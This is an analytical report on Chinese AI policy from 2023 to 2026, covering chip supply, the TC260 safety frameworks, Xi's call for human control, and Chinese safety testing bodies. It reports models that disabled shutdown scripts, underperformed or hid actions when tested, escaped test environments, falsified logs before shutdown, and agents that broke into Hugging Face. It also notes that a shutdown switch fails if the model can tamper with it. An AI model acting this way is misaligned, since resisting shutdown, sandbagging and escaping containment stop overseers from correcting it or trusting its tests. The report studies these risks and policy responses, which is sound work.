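Chinese chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei compensates by joining hundreds or thousands of its own into one system. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 chips with an Nvidia system of 72. Huawei's did about 1.7 times as many calculations a second and used 3.9 times as much power, so each calculation took roughly 2.3 times the electricity.

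China can probably supply the electricity, because it adds generating capacity faster than any other country. Making enough chips is harder. By SemiAnalysis's figures, it takes about three Huawei chips to do the work of one Nvidia chip, and Huawei has to make them without the best equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. At three to one, that would equal fewer than 70,000 Nvidia chips. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, though, and output has presumably grown since.

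Reports that Chinese companies use smuggled Nvidia chips also suggest that they cannot replace them with domestic ones, since they would otherwise have little reason to pay smugglers' prices. Singh reports a claim by a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Mint's *Alice Huang's China links* cites a report that one Chinese company, Litong, has helped to bring in about 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, worth at least $7.5 billion. Litong says it obtained its resources through compliant channels, and none of these claims has been tested in court.

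Chinese investment is smaller too. Ekonomim's *Nvidia ambargosuna Huawei yanıtı* puts the planned cost of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project, at about five times what China spent on AI data centres in the previous five years. This exaggerates the gap because it compares planned spending with actual spending. Still, Chinese researchers say they choose fewer and narrower experiments because they are short of computing power.

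In return for these costs, China gets some protection against losing its supply of foreign chips. A country that buys only Nvidia chips gets better models sooner but can lose its supply at any time, as the customers of Malaysian data centres learned on 16 November 2026. The case for accepting the costs is strong for government offices, power grids and the armed forces, which need a dependable supply more than they need the fastest chip. It is weaker for a laboratory trying to catch up with American companies, because a year's delay may decide whether its work was worth doing.

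Chinese policy partly reflects this difference. State-funded data centres must buy Chinese chips, while private laboratories have had some freedom to get chips wherever they can. The November 2026 US rule limits that freedom, and may do more to move private laboratories to Huawei's chips than the Chinese government's instructions have done.

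## Keeping AI under human control becomes a stated goal, 2023 to 2026

In chip policy, control meant who held the technology. In the same years, Chinese diplomats, Party leaders and standards engineers paid increasing attention to whether people could keep control of AI systems. They adopted a line from the science ministry committee's 2021 ethical norms, that AI must always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). By July 2026, Xi had used it in a speech to foreign heads of state.

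### From the Initiative to the Third Plenum

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. Under the initiative, developers were to make AI more explainable and predictable, keep it under human control, and build systems that others could review, monitor and trace.

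Another passage of the Initiative turns the standard phrase into a list of qualities that AI technology should have: safety, reliability, controllability and fairness (公平性). The state think tank CAICT quotes it in the preface to a December 2024 report on AI risk. Fairness, the new item, covers discrimination by algorithms, but in a text for developing countries it also suggests fairness between states. The Initiative, which is China's main diplomatic text on AI, calls for controllable AI systems and also objects to governments that use technological monopolies to cut others off from AI supplies.

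The Party's Central Committee took up AI safety at its Third Plenum in July 2024, a meeting that traditionally sets economic reforms. Its decision addresses AI in three places. The committee promised policies to develop AI in a passage on industry, called for better management of generative AI in a passage on online content, and told officials to "establish an AI safety supervision system" (建立人工智能安全监管制度) in a clause on public safety.

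The paragraph containing the last clause also covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster response, so the leaders seem to have had accidents and emergencies in mind as well as forbidden speech. The Cyberspace Administration had already been registering chatbots for almost a year, so the instruction to "establish" supervision implies that the leadership wanted more than registration. But the Central Committee didn't name a ministry to do this or set a deadline.

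### Three versions of a safety framework

The most detailed answer came from TC260, the standards committee that had once scored processors for controllability. In September 2024 it published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, which it presented as a way to carry out the Initiative. New versions followed in September of 2025 and 2026.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
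| Types of risk | Flaws in the technology; harm from its use | Adds indirect effects on society, such as lost jobs | Same three types, with new headings for AI agents and robots |
| Grading of risk | A general call to classify systems | Five levels | Keeps grading, in an appendix |
| Loss of control | Last of the ethical risks, as a future possibility | A governing principle | A governing principle, with reported cases |
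| Human command | Users in key sectors must keep AI under human control | People keep the final decision at critical stages | Adds a scheme for managing agents |

TC260 wrote these frameworks with other organisations. For version 2.0, the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, gave guidance, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found Alibaba and Huawei in the acknowledgements alongside leading laboratories and universities. The frameworks therefore reflect what China's policy specialists and large companies could agree on under the regulator's oversight.

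The last of the 26 risks listed in Version 1.0 is that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. A table at the end pairs each risk with a remedy, and for this one TC260 offered only efficient emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. Such controls would help a power company whose software malfunctioned, but would do little about a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

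In a more promising proposal in version 1.0, TC260 called for the state to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold". Such a threshold would also cover strong models that a laboratory has not released, which filing misses. TC260 did not give a number for the threshold.

Version 2.0 replaced the idea of a single threshold with grades. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, users of the scheme grade a system's risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious, based on where it works, how intelligent it is and how many people it affects. If a hospital used one program to book appointments and another to adjust drug doses without a nurse's approval, the dosing program should receive the higher grade, because it works in a more dangerous setting and acts more independently, even though both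 affect the same patients. TC260 left industry regulators to work out the details, and within ten days of publication it was inviting organisations to help draft a formal grading standard.

TC260 also added a governing principle to version 2.0, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). The committee now said that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, beyond what anyone expected, might set off the struggle for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports the reactions of two Chinese specialists. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, read the principle as a guard against dangers to human survival. Both wrote commentaries to promote the framework. Their enthusiasm shows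 which parts they thought worth promoting, but it is weak evidence that officials share the worry.

The framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI puts loss of control first and calls for a system of human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework recommends "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which halt an AI system when its behaviour crosses a set limit.

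A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that were ordered to shut down but altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Other models detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concluded that this behaviour raises new problems for people's ability to operate and interrupt AI, and for the reliability of safety tests.

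A switch that is a script on the same machine as the model works only if the model does not tamper with it. Engineers can put the switch on hardware that the model cannot reach, but an agent with broad access to a company's network can reach many of its systems. Problems with testing may be more serious, because almost everything the Chinese state knows about a model before release comes from tests.

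In 2024 TC260 listed uncontrollable AI last, under ethics, and described it in the future tense. In 2026 it listed models that deceive their testers among the technology's current defects, a few lines after false answers. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction go beyond their ability to foresee and guide it.

Version 3.0 is not mainly about AI escaping human control. Its second category includes the familiar concerns about content, and the committee lists American export controls among the inherent safety risks, in wording very close to the Initiative's 2023 complaint. Innovation is still the "first priority" (第一要务). According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and the right not to have to choose sides.

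### What binds anyone

None of the three frameworks is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes version 1.0 as a "toolbox" and the annual updates as the Cyberspace Administration's way to keep its influence without writing new hard law. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary framework of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its text into standards and rules much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards it would need, and the government has since put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect.

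Labelling was comparatively easy because officials already wanted it and engineers knew how to do it. Developers have no finished standard for proving that people can stop their models. The binding ethics review measures of 2026 require reviewers to check whether users can intervene, but the reviewers are usually a committee within the company itself.

Courts have moved a little further. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, its first on the subject, which adopted the Initiative's four qualities, including controllability. Where no special rule applies, judges decide whether someone was at fault for harm that an AI system caused. They are to consider how autonomous the system was, what its developer did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage. A company that sells a highly autonomous system should therefore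 find it harder to shift responsibility to a customer who had no means of intervening. This may do more than any of the frameworks to get off switches into products, although it applies only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

### Rules for agents

AI agents made human control a practical concern, because an agent can delete files, spend money or attack another computer. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Standard, the agencies want developers to become better at detecting improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. They also want users to know what an agent has decided by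 itself and to keep the final say.

It is hard for users to keep the final say because an agent may take several hundred small steps to finish a task, and a user who has to approve each one will either give up on the agent or approve everything without reading. TC260's scheme in version 3.0 therefore asks for human approval only for high-risk operations. According to OhmyNews, each agent also gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, and when its owner retires it, someone has to cancel its credentials and clear away any processes still running. OhmyNews aptly compares this to managing staff from hiring to departure. The scheme's weakness is that it works only if somebody has correctly labelled the dangerous operations in advance.

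TC260's engineers had prepared some of this in their April report on agents. AI Safety in China noted that the report dealt mostly with everyday dangers such as data leaks, but that its limits on autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system suggested some concern about human control. The committee wanted six of its eight proposed standards ready within one or two years.

China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Most AI standards are recommendations, but Chinese law forbids the sale of products that fail a mandatory one. Brian Tse, who runs the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters that the agent standard would be the first of its kind in the world. The drafters might concentrate on passwords and data, or they might equally include a test of whether people can stop an agent. Such a test would, for the first time in China, make human control a legal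 condition of sale for a whole class of AI.

### Monitor, warn, respond

Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. Outsiders had seen only summaries of his longest remarks on AI, which he made to the Politburo, but Xinhua published this speech in full as Xi's *Full text* (2026). Xi asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", and the second of his four points was that AI must be "secure and controllable" (安全可控).

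The same passage contains a formula that officials had been assembling for years.

| Date | Text | Form of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2017 plan | Monitor risks and give early warning |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Share information on threats; prepare emergency plans and hold drills |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
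| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | The same three parts, as an instruction to ministries and local governments |
| July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Laws and regulations come first; the aim is AI "always under human control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Xi's July sentence, word for word |

The additions of July 2026 change the meaning considerably. In April 2025 the three parts were meant to make AI safe, reliable and controllable, but the wording did not indicate who would control it. In Shanghai the purpose was human control, and law was added to the means. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a much shorter account of the speech, kept the whole sentence, which suggests that officials considered it one of the important lines. TC260 then copied it into the principle on loss of control, and its text matches the Chinese wording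 that the Hong Kong newspaper am730 printed in July.

The formula calls for detection, warnings and emergency response, but nobody has announced who would respond. CNCERT, the national emergency response team for computer networks, already handles network attacks and led the drafting of version 2.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announced version 3.0, instead names two other bodies attached to the internet regulator, a research institute and a technical support centre. The Cyberspace Administration can block a launch, but this power does not cover models that a laboratory uses only internally.

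In a September 2026 article for the Cyberspace Administration's magazine, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence service as minister of state security, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. He also called for a supervision platform to monitor the risks and give early warning, closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and faster legislation, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Because he was still asking for the system to be created quickly, the monitoring part of the formula was probably still an aspiration seventeen months after Xi had put it to the Politburo.

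Chen listed different risks from TC260. He began with hostile forces that use generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He then listed cyberattacks, foreign intelligence agencies that mine Chinese data, and Chinese users who type secrets into foreign chatbots. A platform built around this list would monitor people's misuse of AI and might never detect a model that was deceiving its own developer.

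To detect a model's escape itself, the state would need monitoring inside the laboratories. The American company Anthropic has argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, and Reuters found that China had proposed nothing similar. Version 1.0 asks service providers to report incidents to the "competent authorities", without naming them. So if a Chinese model escaped its test environment, the state would most likely learn of it from the company responsible or from the victim.

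### Who is supposed to be in control

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by human control. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS thought his concern with loss of control was the most interesting new element. Xi had raised it at a Politburo session in January 2026 while discussing future technologies in general, but she knew of no earlier occasion when he had applied it to AI. The phrase about human control had already appeared in the 2021 norms and the 2023 Initiative, but this time Xi used it himself, in public and near the top of a speech.

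Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributed the timing to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, leaders could regulate applications and leave the dangers of the strongest systems to others. As Chinese companies approached the frontier, leaders had to deal with those dangers themselves. This explanation fits TC260's changes between 2024 and 2026 well. It also fits Chinese research, which gives officials reason to worry without foreign warnings. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, a study by the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state company China Mobile, tested ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. According to AI Safety in China, eight of them misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time. Some falsified logs when they expected a shutdown, and better reasoning did not make the models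 behave better.

Arcesati was not sure that the leadership worries about this kind of failure. She pointed to an essay, published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, that used human control in a wider sense, to mean preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. On that view, a society would lose control if its students and officials stopped thinking for themselves, even if its AI systems always followed instructions.

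Sheehan and Singer add a more political interpretation, listing among the Party's fears the risk that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Chen's article supports them, as does the fact that China's binding rules began with online content. OhmyNews writes that Americans fear technology will escape people's control, while China fears it will escape the order of state and society.

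I think this contrast is too simple. The Party relies on tests to control what AI tells the public, and a model that hides its abilities from testers defeats censors as easily as safety engineers. Both fears justify many of the same measures, such as logs, approvals and the power to switch a system off. They differ where the Party itself is the danger. An official who worries about people losing power to machines would have to ask about a police system that no citizen can question, and none of the frameworks pursues that question.

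Other observers saw the speech mainly as diplomacy. Xi also used it to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported as a rebuke to the United States for limiting technology sharing. He celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina argued that such offers were not aimed at the West and would matter most to countries without leading AI laboratories. If China wants those countries to adopt its technology, it has an interest in sounding careful with it.

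Diplomacy explains the speech better than it explains the frameworks. OhmyNews noted that TC260 published version 3.0 shortly before Xi's planned meeting with President Trump, but the committee has released every version during China's annual cybersecurity week in mid-September. Sheehan and Singer noted that version 2.0 came out at that domestic event rather than at the United Nations a week later, and judged that its main readers were Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers. An engineer at Alibaba, for example, can use a list of nearly 30 AI risks with countermeasures.

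### Talks with Washington

The United States and China had already agreed on one application of human control in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow enough for both armed forces to accept, and neither side explained how the other could verify it. It did not cover conventional weapons, where AI can choose targets much faster than an officer can review them.

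In July 2026, Lu wrote that an AI dialogue between China and the United States was "still taking shape", and thought safety might be one of the few areas where the two countries' interests had begun to overlap. In September, after researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said no single country or company could solve the problem alone, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Xi was due in Washington later that month, and PTI expected AI to come up in his talks with Trump. According to OhmyNews, the two governments' technology talks had progressed to designing safety measures and ways to verify them.

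Verification will be difficult because each side counts the other's behaviour as a risk. Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure. The American government restricts chips partly because it fears what Chinese models could do. TC260's framework lists those restrictions as a safety risk in their own right, so a Chinese negotiator who follows it has to raise chips in safety talks. Tse still found that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. That agreement makes it possible to imagine a common test for, say, models that resist shutdown, but either government might still refuse to let the other's inspectors run it.

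### Will Beijing restrict open models?

These measures assume that someone still controls the system. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so anyone can download, change and run them. No one can monitor or recall every copy, and a circuit breaker works only as long as the person running the copy leaves it in place.

TC260 first addressed the risks of open models in version 2.0, where it warned that a flaw in an open model would spread to everything built on it and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks, but found its remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying. In version 3.0 the committee added that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that no developer can repair all the copies at once. It also criticized closed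 models because their developers alone write the safety rules, which outsiders cannot check and users cannot adjust.

Xi encouraged open source in the first of his four points in Shanghai. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China took this as a sign that China was not ready to give up open source, since cheap open models offer a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. She also saw pressure against openness, because rising training costs make companies want to charge for access and stronger models are more dangerous to release openly. She expected more testing of models' abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

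Events that summer supported both sides. In July, agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Its staff used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack, because the more restricted American models proved less useful for the work. They held the model themselves, so they could inspect and adapt it. In August, researchers reported that Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, had got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Because Kimi K3 is also open, anyone can now run it.

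State media treated Kimi K3 as a national success. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is well over the size threshold in the Ministry of Commerce's export proposal of October, so a successor of that size would fall under the restrictions if it were also trained on "important data". Publishing its weights would then presumably count as an export, and the developer would in practice need a licence to publish them.

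The motive for the talk of limits is uncertain, and in July Arcesati could not tell whether it was concern about the models' behaviour or fear that know-how would leak abroad. Concern about behaviour would lead the government to test models and hold back the dangerous ones at home as well, while fear of leaks would lead it to let Chinese companies use them freely and keep them from foreigners. The October proposal, with its threshold of size and rank, looks more like protection of a national asset. It is also hard to reconcile with the action plan that China issued in July 2025, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which begins by describing AI as an international public good.

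A general ban on open models seems unlikely. In September, the Supreme People's Court told judges to consider how open and closed models differ in how risks spread and who can control them. It also allowed some relief from liability for people who give away code modules and disclose the risks. That relief may not extend beyond code to complete models, but judges would have no reason to encourage open-source developers if the government meant to close them down. Limits on the few strongest models, which matter most for loss of control, are much more plausible. Any such limit would have to apply before a model is published, so it would come too late for Kimi K3, which is already on other people's computers.

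## The institutions that study and test AI safety, 2023 to 2026

By the time Xi asked for AI "always under human control" in July 2026, several Chinese institutions were already studying how to test for this. Most are older bodies that added AI safety to their other work. None of them appears able to keep another developer's model off the market. The Cyberspace Administration can, but only when a company wants to offer a service to the public.

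| Body | Who pays | Who it answers to | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No budget of its own in 2025 | Unclear; a planning official has confirmed state backing | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mainly Shanghai city | Its backers, chiefly the city | Only for its own models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Unclear | Apparently Beijing city | No known power |
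| CAICT, a state think tank | The state | The industry ministry, MIIT | No known power |
| TC260's working group on AI safety | Unclear; its leaders have posts elsewhere | The standards committee TC260 | Indirectly, if filing offices adopt its standards |

### A network for talking to other countries

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had such an institute, and Chinese scientists wanted one for China.

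*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a contest to form China's national AI safety institute that lasted most of 2024. In June Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". Institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. In February 2025 the rivals launched a joint body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, at the Paris AI summit, which meant the government did not have to choose between them.

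The Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first and replaces "network" with "association", which makes the body sound more solid than it is. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. CCID is a less obvious member. It is a research centre under MIIT that mostly works on industrial development and coordinates more than 20 bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may provide administrative support or represent the "development" in the name.

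The Association's influence comes from its people. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee whose 2021 norms gave people the right to halt an AI system.

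The founding document proposes early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Association cannot determine whether a model has crossed one. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in its first months. It had an address and a telephone number at Tsinghua. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that its founders mainly had foreign readers in mind. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission has confirmed the government's support, but the Association's exact relationship to the government is unclear.

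The Association's main job so far is to represent China in talks with the British and American institutes, which test models. China set it up in 2025 as a forum, although many observers had expected a testing agency after the Party's Third Plenum called for an "AI safety supervision system" in 2024.

### Three centres in Beijing

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs, is the body in the capital that most resembles a safety institute. Singer and colleagues describe it as working like one for the city, and it appears to evaluate Chinese models. In early 2026 it released a tool for auditing the security of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in China and prompted warnings from the cybersecurity authorities. It is unclear who funds the institute.

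BAAI, which built the Wu Dao models, also does some safety testing but still trains its own models. In March 2025 the United States put it on the Entity List, which bars Americans from supplying it with technology. Americans may still talk to BAAI, but the exact limits on technical discussions are unclear, and AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage exchanges. This could hinder the association BAAI belongs to, whose purpose is to talk to foreigners.

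Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao leads, opened an AI safety hub in July 2026. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, attended the launch and described it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026). Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models, and planned to send students abroad and bring in foreign researchers. Labenz was struck that professors do the work that small independent nonprofits began in the West. One professor told him that colleagues did not discuss their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over lunch, and asked whether Americans really did.

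### What Shanghai AI Laboratory measured

Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the other state-backed bodies in testing models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it worked with the consultancy Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks, the dangers of the most capable models. The two also tested about 20 models, including some from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They ran the tests partly with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

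The team drew a yellow line for early warning and a red line for risk that it considered intolerable.

| Risk | Where the models stood |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All below the yellow line |
| AI doing AI research without control | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication; deception and scheming | Most below the yellow line, some reasoning models above it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most above the yellow line |
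| Biological and chemical weapons | The team could not rule out that most were above the yellow line |

No model crossed a red line. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that the results resembled those of Western laboratories, including the finding that reasoning models were more capable and less safe. The results are good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers worry about the same things and can measure them in the same way. They are weaker evidence of control over releases, because the team tested models that the public could already use.

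Such results also go out of date quickly. In autumn 2025 the laboratory and two partners published PACEbench, a set of hacking tasks on networks with several machines and real defences. Seven leading models solved some simple tasks, but none got past a defence such as a web application firewall, and the researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no significant threat in real attacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. By mid-2026 governments were restricting models because they were good at finding software flaws.

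The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety should improve in step with capability, a principle he calls the "45-degree line". Labenz found that safety visibly lags capability in Chinese models, and reports that Chinese researchers largely accept this. The laboratory also develops the InternLM models, so it has an interest in where the line lies. Still, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* credits it with a dedicated safety programme, a new safety platform, Shu'an, and roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia's database of Chinese research on frontier safety.

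### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs a public Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from China and abroad. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, 40 per cent of the models scored above 80 on a measure of safeguards and 20 per cent below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. On MASK, a test of honesty, four models scored above 80, while 30 per cent scored below 50. Concordia treats honesty as an early sign of whether people can keep control, because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or actions.

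In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform in July, so a change of method may account for part of the increase.

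By July 2026 the monitor had plotted 47 models on capability and safety, across cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models led on both scales. Labenz points out that without these two companies, most of the reported gap between American and Chinese models would disappear. That is a fair comparison of national averages, but it offers little reassurance about any particular Chinese model, since the testing group FAR.AI also found that Chinese models' safeguards were the easiest to bypass.

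Concordia, a private consultancy, produces much of the public evidence on Chinese models. It also advises on AI safety in China and wants foreigners to see that the field exists, so its descriptions of the field call for more caution than its test scores. The scores were not favorable to Chinese companies, and Concordia published them openly in Chinese and English.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the state think tank that helped turn ethical principles into engineering tests in 2021, began publishing results from its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. In November 2025 it released test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated one model "controllable risk", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. "Controllable" here is a grade for how much harm a model might do and has little to do with whether anyone can stop it.

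| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| A non-expert asks for attack code | Working code in 32.7 per cent of attempts |
| The same | 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes |
| Advanced tricks to get past safeguards | Models refused less than 40 per cent of the time |
| Requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7 per cent of the time |

To pass filing, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. This figure is not directly comparable with CAICT's, because CAICT's testers were trying to trick the models. The questions that the filing standard requires chatbots to refuse cover political content and discrimination, so a company could have an excellent filing score and still have a coding model that writes malware for beginners.

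The same report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence as a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT thought it very severe but unlikely soon. The ranking carries some official weight because the four authors came from CAICT, its industry alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. They also observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with Chinese laws and values.

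Three months later CAICT published version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control, model self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for AI agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. The new list was much longer, but CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to two subjects, hallucinations (false answers) and the security of coding models. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

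Companies seem to be free to choose whether to take part in CAICT's safety evaluations. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for the year's first round. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so a poor score does a company little harm. A hospital choosing software could learn from such results that the average model is weak, but not which one to avoid.

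### Zhou Bowen's second job

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Before that, another group had covered AI along with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen chairs WG9, and his four deputies come from CAICT, the national emergency response team CNCERT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center.

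Because the filing offices already work from TC260's standard for generative AI, this group has the most direct route from research to a rule that can delay a launch. ChinaTalk calls it arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. At its first meeting, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results. The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary:

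- grading the security of AI applications;
- assessing how well organisations manage AI security;
- services that imitate people;
- agents;
- guardrails, which are filters and limits around a model;
- data security and personal information.

Agents and guardrails are directly relevant to whether people can control a system. The list does not include biological weapons or deceptive models, though a standard on agents could cover deception.

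Zhou and CAICT's Wei Kai are also among the Association's leaders, so largely the same small group represents China abroad, runs the tests and drafts the standards. This overlap helps ideas spread, and a threshold that Zhou hears about in London could reach a Chinese draft standard within months. But the head of a laboratory that builds models also oversees the rules for testing them, much as a Chinese maker of operating systems once helped to write the scoring standard for operating systems.

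### What companies promised

In December 2024 CAICT's industry alliance published safety commitments by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments closely followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries, including China, had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Association reissued the Chinese commitments in July 2025 with slightly more on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories. In February 2026, 13 companies signed separate commitments on AI agents.

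The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the Seoul commitments, and described compliance elsewhere as patchy. Labenz still found no such frameworks from the Chinese companies in mid-2026. He suggests that the companies and the government both accept that the government sets standards, so a company would overstep by publishing its own. This may explain why the companies have not published frameworks, but it makes their decision to sign odd.

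The most detailed count comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6 per cent |
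| The same, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1 per cent |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9 per cent |

SemiAnalysis counted results for harmful output, privacy, refusals and dangerous abilities, but not general statements that a company had tested a model. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

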